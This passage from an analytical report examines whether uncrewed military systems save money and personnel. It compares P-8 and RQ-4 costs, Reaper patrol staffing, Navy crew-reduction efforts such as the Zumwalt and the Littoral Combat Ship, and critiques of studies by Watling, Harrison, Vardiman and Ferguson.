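In the formula for the mix of people and equipment, a fall in the personnel share as people become more expensive would suggest an elasticity of substitution above 1. These budgets do not reliably show this, because lawmakers had other reasons to buy equipment. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee attributes its recommendation to the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also complains of low munitions stocks and slow procurement.

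Personnel's share also fell in Britain and Norway, as Bove and Cavatorta found, but a budget share doesn't show what a soldier costs there.

### How the Pentagon absorbed the cost

If people became much more expensive yet took no larger share of the budget, the Pentagon had to make other changes. The most obvious was a smaller force, as Cancian (2015) describes in *The Impact of Rising Compensation Costs on Force Structure*, an article for National Defense University Press. In 1994, $130 billion in 2014 prices paid for 1.61 million active-duty troops and 998,000 members of the National Guard and reserves. Twenty years later, $137 billion paid for 1.32 million and 834,000, a total of about 450,000 fewer people for slightly more money.

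The U.S. military also relied more on part-timers. The Guard and reserves made up 26 percent of the force before the Vietnam War, 36 percent by the end of the Cold War and 39 percent in 2015. Cancian illustrates the appeal with a hypothetical in which the personnel budget is frozen and the cost of each person grows 2.5 percent a year. The services then have to find $3.4 billion annually, and could do so by cutting 23,000 active-duty troops or by moving 32,000 positions to the reserves. That works out to savings of about $148,000 for each active-duty position cut and about $106,000 for each one moved to the reserves. Moving a position saves roughly seven-tenths as much as cutting it, but the force keeps a person it can call up later, although that person needs more time to get ready.

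Contractors took over other jobs, such as cooking and maintaining bases. In 2007 the United States had 165,000 troops in Iraq and about the same number of contractors, many of them Iraqis or citizens of other countries. The Pentagon could let the contractors go when the work ended, and it didn't owe them military pensions.

None of these responses requires a new machine, but Cancian also describes the military substituting equipment for people, which he considers a plain case of microeconomics. Adjusted for inflation, procurement spending per service member rose from $37,000 in 1994 to $71,000 in 2014. Uncrewed aircraft had become a large part of the air fleet, and the Navy justified its expensive Ford-class aircraft carriers partly by their smaller crews.

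The rise in procurement per head is weaker evidence that equipment is replacing people than it looks. Cancian himself calls the 1990s a "procurement holiday", so 1994 is a low starting point. The cut in the force also raises the figure. With 17 percent fewer people, procurement per head would have risen about 21 percent even if total procurement had not grown. Some of the spending also goes on aircraft carriers, which need crews of thousands.

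According to Cancian, the Navy and Air Force cut personnel in the 2000s and planned to spend the savings on new equipment, but rising compensation for the people who remained used up the savings. This complicates the usual argument that expensive personnel push armed forces to buy machines. Because the same budget pays for both, high personnel costs can also delay the purchase of machines that would replace people.

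### What machines cost

Quoted prices for military machines are calculated in different ways, and the method can change a price by more than the difference between competing aircraft. The table below combines budget figures, averages that include development costs, and outside estimates.

| Machine | Price of one | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| P-8 patrol aircraft, crewed | $307 million | Average acquisition cost, used by CBO in 2021 |
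| F-35A fighter, crewed | About $141 million | Budget figure, 2027 Senate bill: $704 million for five |
| Global Hawk, uncrewed | $239 million | Average acquisition cost, used by CBO in 2021 |
| Global Hawk, uncrewed | $93 million | Flyaway cost, 2014 budget document |
| Small scouting boat, uncrewed | $0.7 million | 2014 budget document |
| Shahed-136 one-way attack drone | Tens of thousands of dollars | Press and think-tank estimates from the first years of the war in Ukraine |
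| Small first-person-view drone | A few hundred dollars | Press and think-tank estimates from the same years |

The F-35 figure comes from *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the Senate Appropriations Committee's bill by the committee's Republicans. *Costing for the Future* (Valerdi and Ryan, 2016) quotes the Global Hawk's flyaway cost and the boat's price from budget documents. A flyaway cost covers the aircraft as it leaves the factory with its equipment. An average acquisition cost also spreads development and items such as spare parts over the fleet. For the Global Hawk, the average acquisition cost is $239 million, more than two and a half times the flyaway cost of $93 million. Both figures are correct, so advocates of crewed and uncrewed aircraft could each quote the one that helps their case.

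The bottom rows describe a different kind of product. A pilot steers a small first-person-view drone through a video link, often straight into the target. These drones gave armed forces a new, very cheap way to do some jobs that artillery, missiles or infantry had done before, but the Global Hawk did not become cheaper when they appeared.

For such drones, the pilot's pay may matter little. Suppose a pilot costs $110,400 a year, CBO's figure for the median enlisted member, and uses ten $500 drones a day. The drones would cost $1.8 million a year, so doubling the pilot's pay would raise the combined cost by less than 6 percent. A commander would save more by wasting fewer drones than by employing fewer pilots.

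A hypothetical $100 guidance module that steers a $500 drone through the last few hundred metres of its flight would raise the drone's price by 20 percent. It would pay for itself if it lifted the number of hits per hundred drones from 30 to more than 36, even if the army still needed just as many pilots. The army would then have a financial reason to buy drones that steer themselves at the end of their flight, and the price of soldiers would hardly enter into the calculation.

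RAND compared reusable aircraft with expendable ones and found the reusable design substantially cheaper if a conflict required more than a few sorties. The exceptions were long periods of high losses, very high recovery costs, and systems that a force would use only a few times. Suppose an expendable aircraft costs $300,000 per sortie, while a reusable one costs $1 million to buy and $50,000 to recover and prepare each time. If the enemy shoots down the reusable aircraft on one sortie in ten, it costs an average of $150,000 per sortie. The two cost the same at a loss rate of one in four, and above that rate the expendable aircraft is cheaper. A force therefore needs to estimate the loss rate, as well as compare prices, to decide whether to buy attritable drones.

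### Why repetition lowers prices, and what stops it

People who argue that machines will keep getting cheaper usually have a learning curve in mind. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described how the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. Workers get faster, managers remove wasted steps, and a larger order justifies better tools. In symbols, the cost of the nth unit is

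C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

where b measures the speed of learning. On an "80 percent curve", each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent and b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $10,000, the second costs $8,000, the fourth $6,400 and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, about $1,070.

How far unit costs fall depends on the number built, not on the passage of time. A factory that makes hundreds of thousands of small drones doubles its total output many times. It also buys cameras, batteries and chips that makers of phones and toys have already produced by the million. A programme for a few dozen large aircraft ends after five or six doublings, and each further doubling would require the factory to build as many aircraft as it has built so far.

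More demanding requirements can cancel the savings from building more machines. On the 80 percent curve, a 25 percent increase in a machine's cost, which could come from a new sensor, a radio that resists jamming or a stronger wing, cancels the saving from one doubling of output. Changing the design may also return part of the production process to the start of the curve. Suppose the first aircraft of any design costs $100 million. If the factory builds 64 identical aircraft, the last costs about $26 million. If it builds 16 each of four designs that share nothing, the last of each costs about $41 million.

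Copying software costs almost nothing, so its cost per machine falls as the fleet grows. If a company spends $200 million on target-recognition software, that works out at $2 million per aircraft in a fleet of 100 and $200 per drone in a fleet of a million. Autonomy is therefore cheaper per machine for armies that buy in bulk. Its cost is also hard to estimate in advance. Valerdi and Ryan found in 2016 that nobody had built a statistical cost model specifically for uncrewed autonomous systems, partly because too few of these systems had existed long enough to provide the data. They proposed combining five existing models, for hardware, software, management, performance and weight.

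### The Global Hawk becomes more expensive

The RQ-4 Global Hawk is a large uncrewed surveillance jet that can stay at high altitude for more than a day. In 2006 its rising cost breached the limits of the Nunn–McCurdy law, which requires the Pentagon to report to Congress and reconsider programmes whose unit cost rises too far. The Pentagon set a new baseline for the programme in 2007, but by 2010 government analysts estimated that the average procurement cost per aircraft had risen another 23 percent.

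Fox, Kodzwa and colleagues (2011) investigated the causes in *Global Hawk*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. Part of their account fits the story of rising ambitions. The earliest production version carried up to 2,000 pounds of cameras and radar, and later ones carried 3,000 pounds on a larger airframe. The Air Force wanted one of the later versions to replace the U-2, a crewed spy plane from the 1950s, so it had to intercept signals as well as take pictures. But the Air Force began producing the aircraft before the signals sensor was ready, and then planned to refit 11 of them. The whole production run was to be 77 aircraft in four versions, which left the manufacturer little chance to become more efficient with practice.

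Higher sensor costs accounted for 20 percent of the growth, and spare parts for 15 percent. New ground station and communications designs accounted for 14 percent, and a shift towards the more expensive versions for another 14 percent.

When Fox and colleagues ranked the underlying causes, however, they put poor performance by the government and its contractors first, followed by unrealistic estimates of cost and schedule. Buying more of the expensive versions came last of the five causes. Some of the increase came from things the programme had to deliver but the 2007 baseline had left out, rather than from higher prices. Fox and colleagues also considered it essentially impossible to say exactly how much each root cause had added. The Global Hawk is evidence that removing the pilot does not protect a programme from the ordinary troubles of military procurement, but it is weaker evidence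 that new requirements alone made the aircraft expensive.

Running costs can grow as well. The US Government Accountability Office's *DOD Identified Critical Cost Growth* (2026) reports critical growth in operating and support costs for 14 systems across 36 Pentagon reviews of weapon systems. These costs include repairs, parts, contractors and the people who operate and maintain the equipment. CBO expects the Pentagon's costs for wages, services and materials all to rise faster than general inflation. If people and large weapon systems both get around 2 percent more expensive each year, as American personnel did after 1973 and British equipment did by MacDonald's account, their relative price stays the same.

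### The cost of an hour in the air

CBO's 2021 *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* provides the best official comparison of a crewed and an uncrewed aircraft, the Navy's P-8 patrol plane and the Air Force's RQ-4 drone. The RQ-4 cost 38 percent less per flying hour to operate and support. Once CBO included the cost of acquiring the aircraft, the advantage shrank to 17 percent, even though the RQ-4 was also cheaper to acquire.

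The explanation is amortisation, which means spreading the purchase price over the hours an aircraft flies before it crashes or retires. *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft*, a post on the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk, quotes the figures needed to follow the calculation. The rows for acquisition cost per hour and lifetime hours are calculated from the other rows.

| | RQ-4, uncrewed | P-8, crewed |
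|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost per aircraft | $239 million | $307 million |
| Flying hours per aircraft per year | 945 | 589 |
| Recurring cost per flying hour | $18,700 | $29,900 |
| Acquisition cost per flying hour | $16,500 | $12,400 |
| **Life-cycle cost per flying hour** | **$35,200** | **$42,300** |
| Implied flying hours in a lifetime | About 14,500 | About 24,800 |

Subtracting recurring cost from life-cycle cost gives the RQ-4 an acquisition cost of $16,500 per flight hour. Dividing its total acquisition cost of $239 million by $16,500 gives a working life of about 14,500 hours, or 15 years at 945 hours a year. The same calculation for the P-8 gives 24,800 hours, or 42 years at its lower annual flying rate. If the RQ-4 could also fly 24,800 hours, its acquisition cost per hour would drop to about $9,700 and its life-cycle cost advantage over the P-8 would grow from 17 to 33 percent.

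Accidents add to the cost of uncrewed aircraft. Between 1994 and 2019, the fleet lost 23 uncrewed RQ-4s per million flying hours, while the Navy had lost none of its crewed P-8s. If that rate held steady, more than a quarter of RQ-4s would be lost before reaching 14,500 hours. The accident rate of uncrewed aircraft has fallen over time, so a newer fleet might do better.

An RQ-4 costs $17.7 million a year to run and a P-8 $17.6 million, based on the recurring cost per hour and the hours each flies. The RQ-4's 38 percent saving per hour therefore comes entirely from flying more hours for about the same yearly bill. This is an advantage if the Air Force needs the hours, and an aircraft with no crew aboard to tire is well suited to long flights. But a government that only wants to spend less on running its aircraft would have to buy fewer of them, because exchanging one P-8 for one RQ-4 would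 save nothing.

The comparison has other limits. The RQ-4's flying hours were recorded from 2014 to 2018, but the P-8's are a projection, and the Navy had been flying its P-8s more than projected. Acquisition Talk points out that the P-8 was early in its life, when aircraft tend to need less repair, and that it can carry more equipment than the RQ-4. The blog suggests that comparing the crewed E-11A with the uncrewed EQ-4B would have been fairer, since both relay battlefield communications. CBO notes that people on board can make some missions more likely to succeed. But on dangerous flights, an uncrewed aircraft is safer because no crew can be killed or captured.

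### A rate of $737 an hour

Much larger savings appear in public debate. In an article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the naval fellow Daniel Vardiman quoted Pentagon reimbursement rates of $737 an hour for the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed, remotely operated aircraft, and $22,397 for the crewed U-2. At those rates, the U-2 costs about 30 times as much per hour.

A reimbursement rate is what the Pentagon charges when somebody else uses an aircraft, not the aircraft's life-cycle cost. The $737 rate can't cover everyone involved. If an aircraft needed twelve people, like the hypothetical border-surveillance aircraft, and flew 1,000 hours a year, those people would cost more than $1,300 an hour at CBO's figure for enlisted personnel. CBO put the MQ-9 among aircraft with recurring costs of roughly $5,000 an hour or less, alongside the RC-26, a small crewed propeller aircraft. Neither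 the reimbursement rate nor CBO's recurring-cost figure includes the purchase price.

The two aircraft are also hard to compare because they do different jobs. The U-2 flies high enough to avoid most threats and can see far into hostile territory, while the Predator, the MQ-9's predecessor, flew lower and was used to watch the ground below. Vardiman argues that the Predator filled a gap more than it replaced the U-2, and that demand for it then rose sharply. If so, its low hourly cost may have increased total spending, because commanders asked for surveillance they had never had.

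Hourly costs can mislead even when two aircraft have the same mission. In 2015 Northrop Grumman announced that its Global Hawk cost half as much per hour as the "manned alternative", the U-2. Dragon Lady Today's *The Cost-Per-Flying Hour Debate* (2015), by a writer with a book on the U-2, objected that the Army, Navy and Air Force each calculate hourly costs differently and that an office under the defence secretary produces a fourth set. Nobody could check the company's claim from public sources.

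Hourly rates also depend on how much an aircraft flies. *Metrics to Compare Aircraft Operating and Support Costs in DoD*, a RAND report, illustrates this in an appendix with an aircraft that has $10 million a year in fixed costs and uses $10,000 an hour in fuel and parts. At 1,000 hours a year, it costs $20,000 an hour. If the Air Force halves its flying to save money, the total falls from $20 million to $15 million, but the hourly cost rises to $30,000. The aircraft now looks less efficient, although the Air Force is spending less on it. This effect lowers the hourly cost of uncrewed aircraft, which by CBO's count flew about twice as many hours a year as crewed ones with similar missions.

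### What the United States spends on autonomy now

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for much more money for uncrewed systems. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported a request of $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which had received $225.9 million the year before. The $75 billion in the headline also covers defences against drones. The DAWG request was more than a quarter of the size of the $205 billion request for military personnel.

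The increase is smaller than the difference between the two DAWG figures. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the request "consolidates and expands" oversight of uncrewed systems, with $53.6 billion for everything from procurement to training and upkeep. Some of that money would have gone to drones anyway, under other headings. The figure also includes the cost of people who train on the machines and maintain them, so not all of it is spending on equipment instead of labour.

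Congress had not agreed to it by late November either. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon was counting on reconciliation for $350 billion of its total request, the part that Rogers dismissed. The Senate committee's bill sets aside $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG to bring more of its work into the regular budget. The bill provides about 33 times as much, $202.9 billion, for the pay and benefits of service members and their families, although the $6.2 billion may not include every uncrewed system in the bill. It also provides $11.1 billion to buy, modify and sustain the crewed F-35.

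In the same year as the jump for DAWG, the Pentagon asked for an extra $8.3 billion for personnel, including a raise well above the usual formula for the most junior troops. If it were buying autonomy to escape the cost of soldiers, we might expect it to hold down pay or cut positions to finance the machines. With a budget growing this fast, the government could try to pay for more people and more machines.

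## Studies of how many people uncrewed forces need

In June 2022 Jack Watling, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute, accompanied a Ukrainian reconnaissance unit that wanted to fly a camera drone over Russian positions. Although the drone was autonomous, eight people drove a convoy of vehicles into no-man's-land, set up a communications array and held their position for several hours. The job needed an operator, a technician and a communications specialist, and the rest had to protect those three. Other people surveyed the radio spectrum so that planners could choose a flight path, and analysts studied the pictures.

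Watling (2024), in *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces*, expects robots to move soldiers to other tasks, and probably to increase both the number of people and the range of skills that an army needs. Leaders of Western armies, which are struggling to recruit, often say that robots will make up for the missing soldiers, but Watling writes that for land forces this is "entirely without evidence".

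### Twelve soldiers with and without a robot

Watling's main example is an infantry squad of 12 soldiers in three fire teams. The army gives the squad a small tracked vehicle with a machine gun and sensors, and a small surveillance drone. The two assault teams stay as they are, because the vehicle can't storm a trench, climb into a building or deal with prisoners.

The third team provides covering fire. In tests, robots have done this faster and more accurately than a human machine gunner. But they judge context badly. Watling has seen them keep shooting at targets they had already killed and get stuck at a farm gate, so someone has to stay with the vehicle and supervise it. That person needs a companion who can help if they are wounded. The drone's operator shouldn't be alone either, because someone looking into goggles or at a screen can't see what is happening nearby.

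Assuming four soldiers in each team, the count looks like this:

| Task | Without machines | With machines |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | 8 | 8 |
| Covering fire | 4 | 2 (supervisor and companion) |
| Drone surveillance | 0 | 2 (operator and companion) |
| **Total** | **12** | **12** |

The ground robot in Watling's example halves the number of people who provide covering fire, and the squad uses the people this frees for surveillance it didn't have before. An army that wanted only the old squad's abilities could manage with ten people. It could also use one fewer person if the same companion looked after both the supervisor and the drone operator. The example is better evidence that armies will give the freed people other work than that the robots don't save labour.

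Watling concedes that an army needs fewer people per robot if it concentrates its robots in one unit. Two people could oversee the engagements of an entire platoon of robots armed with anti-tank missiles, though others would have to take over while those two slept. The robots also need far more maintenance than a machine gun, which a platoon can keep running with help from the battalion's armourer. A robot that breaks down or drives into soft ground, as some did in trials on Salisbury Plain, is too heavy to lift, so the battalion needs a recovery vehicle, which itself needs a crew and repairs. The battalion probably also needs a software specialist in addition to the mechanic who fixes the tracks.

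Suppose the old anti-tank platoon had 30 soldiers and the new one needs six overseers to cover three shifts. The army saves people only if maintenance, recovery, software and protection need fewer than 24 more people. Watling expects the total to be comparable, based on his experience of trials and of the war, but he doesn't count it.

Even if the total stays at 30, fewer people may take part in decisions to use force. The robots displace gunners, each of whom helped decide when to fire, and most of the people who replace those gunners repair and guard machines.

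Some of the additional work is defending against the enemy's machines. An army that faces drones and jamming needs short-range air defence and electronic warfare specialists throughout its units, whether or not it has any robots itself, so not all of these specialists should be counted as people its own uncrewed systems require.

### How many people a Reaper patrol needs

Among uncrewed aircraft, analysts have most often counted the staff of the Predator and the Reaper. A patrol keeps at least one aircraft over an area around the clock. The US Air Force has also called this an orbit, a combat air patrol or a combat line. In the 2021 CSIS study of remotely crewed systems, Todd Harrison put the direct staff at 108 people for four aircraft. Of these, 49 worked at the control centre, usually in the United States, and 59 were near the runway overseas.

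A single round-the-clock patrol needs ten pilots and ten sensor operators at the control centre. Each pilot spends an average of about 17 of the week's 168 hours at the controls, because duty limits and rest requirements keep the figure low. Three more pilots and three more sensor operators work near the runway, because a satellite signal takes more than half a second to reach the aircraft and return, too long for someone in the United States to land it by hand. Over half of the patrol's 108 people are maintainers.

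Other counts of the same sort of patrol are much higher:

| Source | Patrol | People |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Predator or Reaper, direct staff only | 108 |
| Watling | Reaper, everyone involved, 2010s | Up to 150 |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine | Predator or Reaper, Air Force figure | About 170 |
| The Guardian | One area for 24 hours | About 210 |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine | Global Hawk, Air Force figure | About 260 |

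Most of the disagreement is about whether to count intelligence staff. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists about 95 people who process the video and intercepted signals, including their leaders and technicians. Without them, its total is about 117, close to Harrison's. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* quotes an Air Force spokesman who said the Global Hawk's 260 people included about 160 imagery analysts.

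Harrison argues that a comparison between crewed and uncrewed aircraft should leave out analysts. A crewed aircraft that carried the same sensors for the same number of hours would produce the same amount of video, and the Air Force would need as many people to watch it. General Atomics, which makes the Predator and the Reaper, helped pay for the study, but the argument is sound for a comparison of two ways to do the same job.

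Watling looks at how the size of a force changes after it buys drones. The Predator at first seemed to reduce the number of people needed, since a few two-person crews could provide coverage that would have taken several crewed aircraft, and nobody had to stand by to rescue a pilot. Then commanders noticed that it could also collect signals and photograph a much wider area than its crew was watching. They wanted that information, so the Air Force hired many analysts to interpret it. On this view, the analysts count among the people drones need, because the Air Force would not have hired so many of them otherwise.

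Flying hours support Watling's account of demand. The Air Force's Predators and Reapers flew 385,000 hours in fiscal year 2017, roughly six times as many as all its crewed surveillance aircraft combined. The U-2 fleet flew 16,000 to 17,000 hours a year from 2010 to 2017, even as the Global Hawk fleet's annual hours grew to more than 32,000. Harrison concludes that the uncrewed aircraft and their staff were an addition to the force.

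Personnel cost per flying hour was considerably lower for the Reaper than for crewed surveillance aircraft, yet the total number of people in aerial surveillance rose. By the time the U.S. Air Force was flying 60 patrols a day, those patrols required thousands of people from more than 30 career fields. If commanders had wanted no more flying hours than before, the Air Force might have needed fewer people. Harrison thinks uncrewed tankers, transports or missile ships could still reduce staffing, because a peacetime force would not have to operate them continuously.

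### One gun and the whole ship

Automation has reduced the crew needed for the US Navy's five-inch gun, but not the total crew of the destroyers that carry it. The gun took 15 to 27 sailors to operate in the Second World War, according to Vardiman's article for the Atlantic Council, and takes six on today's Arleigh Burke destroyers. A wartime Fletcher-class destroyer had a crew of 329, and an Arleigh Burke has between 300 and 400.

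Vardiman explains that when the gun crew shrank, the Navy moved the sailors it saved to new missions elsewhere on the ship, including ballistic-missile defence and launching Tomahawk cruise missiles. Vardiman predicts that savings in manpower "will never materialize", because armed forces always want to do more with each system.

That is too strong a conclusion to draw from the gun. An Arleigh Burke displaces roughly four times as much as a Fletcher and does things that no ship could do in 1943. The Navy got a far more powerful ship for about the same number of sailors, which is a large gain in output per person. It chose more firepower over a smaller crew, but a navy with a smaller budget or too few recruits might choose the smaller crew. Vardiman does say that more research is needed on whether the pattern holds generally.

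### Ships with smaller crews

In 2001 the US Navy began cutting the crews of existing ships under an initiative called "optimal manning". GAO's *Military Readiness* found that crews on cruisers and destroyers fell by about 16 percent between 2001 and 2009. In 2010 the Navy decided that the cuts had harmed its ships' readiness and started adding sailors back.

GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) compared ships' costs before and after the Navy cut crew sizes. Personnel costs fell for most types of ship, but higher maintenance costs offset the savings, and the repair backlog grew. Navy officials blamed smaller crews, longer deployments and other factors, and GAO didn't separate their effects. In testimony the same year, GAO said the Navy had cut crews without adequate analysis and that the cuts contributed to overwork and safety risks.

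A warship's crew has to maintain the ship as well as operate it. In Navy Times' *Navy masking extent of manning shortfalls in the surface fleet* (2021), the RAND analyst Bradley Martin says that most of the work on merchant ships is standing watch, while sailors on warships also have a great deal of maintenance to do and an "unending need for preservation". Automation can take over a watch at a control panel much more easily than it can scrape off rust. Stancy's *How a sailor shortage is crippling ship maintenance at sea* reports a later GAO survey in which 63 percent of executive officers, the second-in-command on each ship, said that insufficient manning made repairs at sea moderately to extremely difficult. Automation did not cause those shortages, but they affected the same kind of maintenance work.

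The Navy also designed new ships around small crews. It wanted the destroyer that became the Zumwalt to have a crew about 70 percent smaller than the previous class had. GAO's *Military Personnel* (2003) estimated that this could save $18 billion over the life of 32 ships, but the Navy bought only three. According to Defense Daily's *Navy Manning Up the DDG-1000 Zumwalt*, the core crew rose to 147, or 175 with the helicopter crew, because the propulsion plant and computer networks needed more attention. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy DDG-51 and DDG-1000 Destroyer Programs* (2017) puts the crew at 142, compared with roughly 300 on the Navy's other destroyers and its cruisers. That is about half the usual size, a much smaller reduction than the Navy wanted.

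GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding*, an audit from March 2020, traced the growth in crews to a common mistake by cost estimators, who had accepted the programmes' assumptions about crew size without testing what would happen if those assumptions were wrong. The automated systems then proved less reliable than planned, and the Navy put sailors back on board.

The same audit contains a more encouraging case, the Ford-class aircraft carrier. The previous class had a total crew of 5,200, including the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The Navy first estimated 4,476 for the Ford, but by December 2019 the Pentagon's testing office put the number at 4,656 to 4,758. The estimated yearly cost of operating and supporting the ship rose from $278 million to $391 million, but was still 20 percent below the $490 million for the older carriers. The Ford therefore seems to need about a tenth fewer people,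 though the reduction may not last. The crew estimate is for a ship with every post filled, which the Navy normally can't achieve, and GAO calculated that allowing for the usual vacancies would take at least 200 more sailors.

### The Littoral Combat Ship's missing sailors

The Navy tried to move most of the maintenance for the Littoral Combat Ship (LCS), a small warship for coastal waters, off the ship. Automated systems would monitor the equipment, and contractors on shore would maintain and repair it.

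GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2021) reports that the core crew grew from 40 sailors in 2003 to 70. Part of this increase comes from a change in definition. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* of February 2022 explains that the Navy had been sending a core crew of 50 to sea with a separate crew for the mission equipment, and then merged the two. An earlier GAO summary gives the original plan as 55 to 60, which is probably a fairer starting point than 40. A crew of 70 is still small compared with those of the Navy's other surface ships, which average from 200 to more than 300.

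However, each deployable LCS has two crews, which swap every four or five months. That makes 140 sailors per ship, although the Navy gets more time at sea in return. Contractors come aboard for routine maintenance every month, usually for five days. US law generally bars foreign contractors from certain work on these ships, so the Navy has to fly Americans to wherever the ship is. Travel for a single maintenance order could cost more than $1 million.

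The Navy had expected maintenance to cost $7.1 million a year for each Littoral Combat Ship (LCS), but it cost $21 million. At the Congressional Budget Office's figure for an enlisted member, the difference would pay for about 125 sailors, nearly enough to bring the crew of 70 up to 200. The comparison is rough because a bigger crew wouldn't have prevented all of the extra cost. The LCS also had engine failures and commercial equipment for which the Navy lacked technical data.

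A small crew is also vulnerable when someone leaves, because each LCS sailor has to be able to do several jobs. An engineman, for example, must also know how to manage hazardous materials. The Navy can struggle to find a replacement with the right combination of skills.

After a review in 2016, the Navy decided to form teams of its own personnel to take over much of the contractors' maintenance of the LCS. Officials estimated that these teams would do 95 percent of the contractors' work on the ship itself, other than major overhauls. GAO doubted this was feasible, and found that Navy leaders and the fleet disagreed on how many teams to create. If the plan works, sailors will again maintain the ship but won't be counted in its crew, so crew size alone would make it look as if jobs had been cut when they had only moved to the maintenance teams.

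All of these ships have people aboard who can fix a pump at sea. For an uncrewed ship, either the designers have to make the equipment reliable enough to run unattended for the whole voyage, or the navy has to send people out to repair it, which can be expensive, as the LCS showed.

### A simulated war in Korea

South Korea had about 500,000 active troops in 2022, North Korea has about 1.28 million, and the South's population is shrinking. Korean simulations of single battles suggest that one uncrewed system can do the work of two or three soldiers. *The Impact of Automation on Combat Effectiveness*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, simulates a long series of battles, in which repaired machines and recovered soldiers return to the fight.

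The model comes from ecology, where researchers use it to study predators and their prey. Each army has machines, soldiers and maintenance staff. Machines can destroy anything. Soldiers can kill enemy soldiers and maintenance staff but can't harm machines. Maintenance staff don't fight, but without them damaged machines don't return. In the usual notation for such models, the number of soldiers in army A changes at the rate

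dH/dt = −γ H M′ − ε H H′ + ζ H (1 − H/K)

where H is the number of soldiers in army A, and M′ and H′ are the enemy's machines and soldiers. γ and ε measure how deadly those machines and soldiers are, ζ is the rate at which wounded soldiers return, and K is a ceiling equal to the army's original number of soldiers. Only enemy machines can reduce the number of machines, and the maintenance staff limit how many go back into action. Neither side gets reinforcements, and the war goes on until one army has nothing left.

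The article describes four scenarios. Army A stands for South Korea and army B for North Korea. In all four, army B has 50 machines, 100 soldiers and 30 maintenance staff.

| Army A: machines / soldiers / maintenance staff | Winner | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 / 30 | A | 175 battles |
| 100 / 50 / 30 | A | 25 battles |
| 50 / 100 / 50 | B | Considerably longer than the first two |
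| 100 / 100 / 30 | A | 15 battles |

The article concludes that adding machines helps more than adding people, and that strengthening both is better than replacing soldiers with machines. Neither conclusion is secure. Since soldiers can't damage machines in this model, an army with twice as many machines has an overwhelming advantage from the start. And the fourth scenario gives army A 50 more soldiers than the second without any offsetting loss. The comparison doesn't help a planner who is short of people decide how to divide a fixed number of them.

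In the third scenario, the two armies are identical except that army A has 20 more maintenance staff, and army A loses. The article attributes this to the high cost of sustaining people, which it says the ceiling K represents. But K only limits how far numbers can recover, and the rules include no budget that the extra staff could use up. Army A ought to do better with more people to repair its machines, so its loss may be an artifact of the equations rather than evidence about real wars.

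The article's most important assumption about staffing is that 30 maintenance staff can look after either 50 or 100 machines. It also assumes that nobody operates the machines. If each machine replaces two and a half soldiers, 50 machines replace 125, and the army saves 95 people after adding the 30 maintenance staff. If each machine also needs a supervisor and a companion, as in Watling's squad, that adds 100 people, and the army needs five more than before. If each machine replaced three soldiers instead, the army would save 20 people, even with the supervisors and companions. A small error in what a machine can do, or in how many people look after it, is enough to change whether the army saves people. The article acknowledges that its values for lethality and repair need to be more reliable.

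### The case against planning for a smaller army

Watling and Harrison count the people who run the machines. A force also needs people to replace its losses and hold ground, and it may need many more of them in a long war than in peacetime. Ferguson, a US Army major and historian, bases an argument on this need in *Ghost in the Machine* (Texas National Security Review, 2025). Ferguson supports developing uncrewed weapons but objects to using them to justify smaller forces.

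Ferguson collects predictions that robots would replace soldiers. In 2014 General Robert Cone, who then ran the US Army's training and doctrine command, suggested they could replace a quarter of American troops by 2030. In 2017 a British analyst expected the US military to have more combat robots than soldiers by 2025. In 2020 the head of the British armed forces said robots could make up a quarter of the army within a decade. The British Army has shrunk by 30 percent since 2000 and the Royal Air Force by 41 percent. Ferguson fears such forecasts are becoming self-fulfilling because governments cut troops first and then depend on machines to fill the gap.

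The argument against this is that, historically, when both sides have similar technology and one is fighting for survival, each finds ways to counter the other's weapons, and the war grows until only large numbers of people can settle it. American leaders expected nuclear weapons to make big armies unnecessary, but then needed a big army to fight in Korea. Before the invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks envisioned a new kind of war with technology that had been science fiction ten years earlier. The United States eventually had more than 100,000 troops in Iraq and more than 100,000 in Afghanistan.

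These cases are good evidence that governments overestimate new weapons. They are weaker evidence about how many people an uncrewed force needs, because Ferguson doesn't count staff or compare units with and without robots. A future robot might also do an infantryman's work on the ground, which none of the earlier weapons could. The cuts in Britain don't show that ministers believed the forecasts, since ministers could have made the same cuts to save money.

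Ferguson points out that an enemy that can't reach the soldiers has more reason to attack the people behind the machines, including operators, maintainers and the engineers who design them. In 2024 American and German intelligence agencies foiled a Russian plot to kill the head of a German arms manufacturer that was supplying Ukraine. Protecting such people also takes labour, which staffing tables omit. Much of that work may fall to police forces and companies rather than the armed forces.

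### Why the numbers go out of date

A staffing study records how many people a force uses with a particular machine, task and set of rules, so the number can change even when the machine stays the same. After GAO criticised the Navy's standard working week, the Navy reassessed how much productive time a sailor has and recalculated the crew of its Arleigh Burke destroyers. It concluded that each ship needed 32 more people.

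Staffing numbers also depend on habit. In 2009 the Air Force said it could apply crewed-aircraft staffing models to uncrewed aircraft, and it organised its Predator squadrons accordingly. It required its pilots to be officers and had them land the aircraft by hand, while the Army used enlisted operators and an automatic landing system. So the Air Force needed some of the 108 people in Harrison's count because of choices that the Army had already made differently.

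Harrison recommends that the Air Force adopt automatic take-off and landing, combine the jobs of pilot and sensor operator, and let one person control several aircraft. His staffing figures make it possible to estimate what each change would save on one patrol:

| Change, each added to the one before | People per patrol |
|---|---|
| Staffing in 2021 | 108 |
| Aircraft takes off and lands by itself | 102 |
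| One person does both operators' jobs | 92 |
| Each operator controls two aircraft | 87 |
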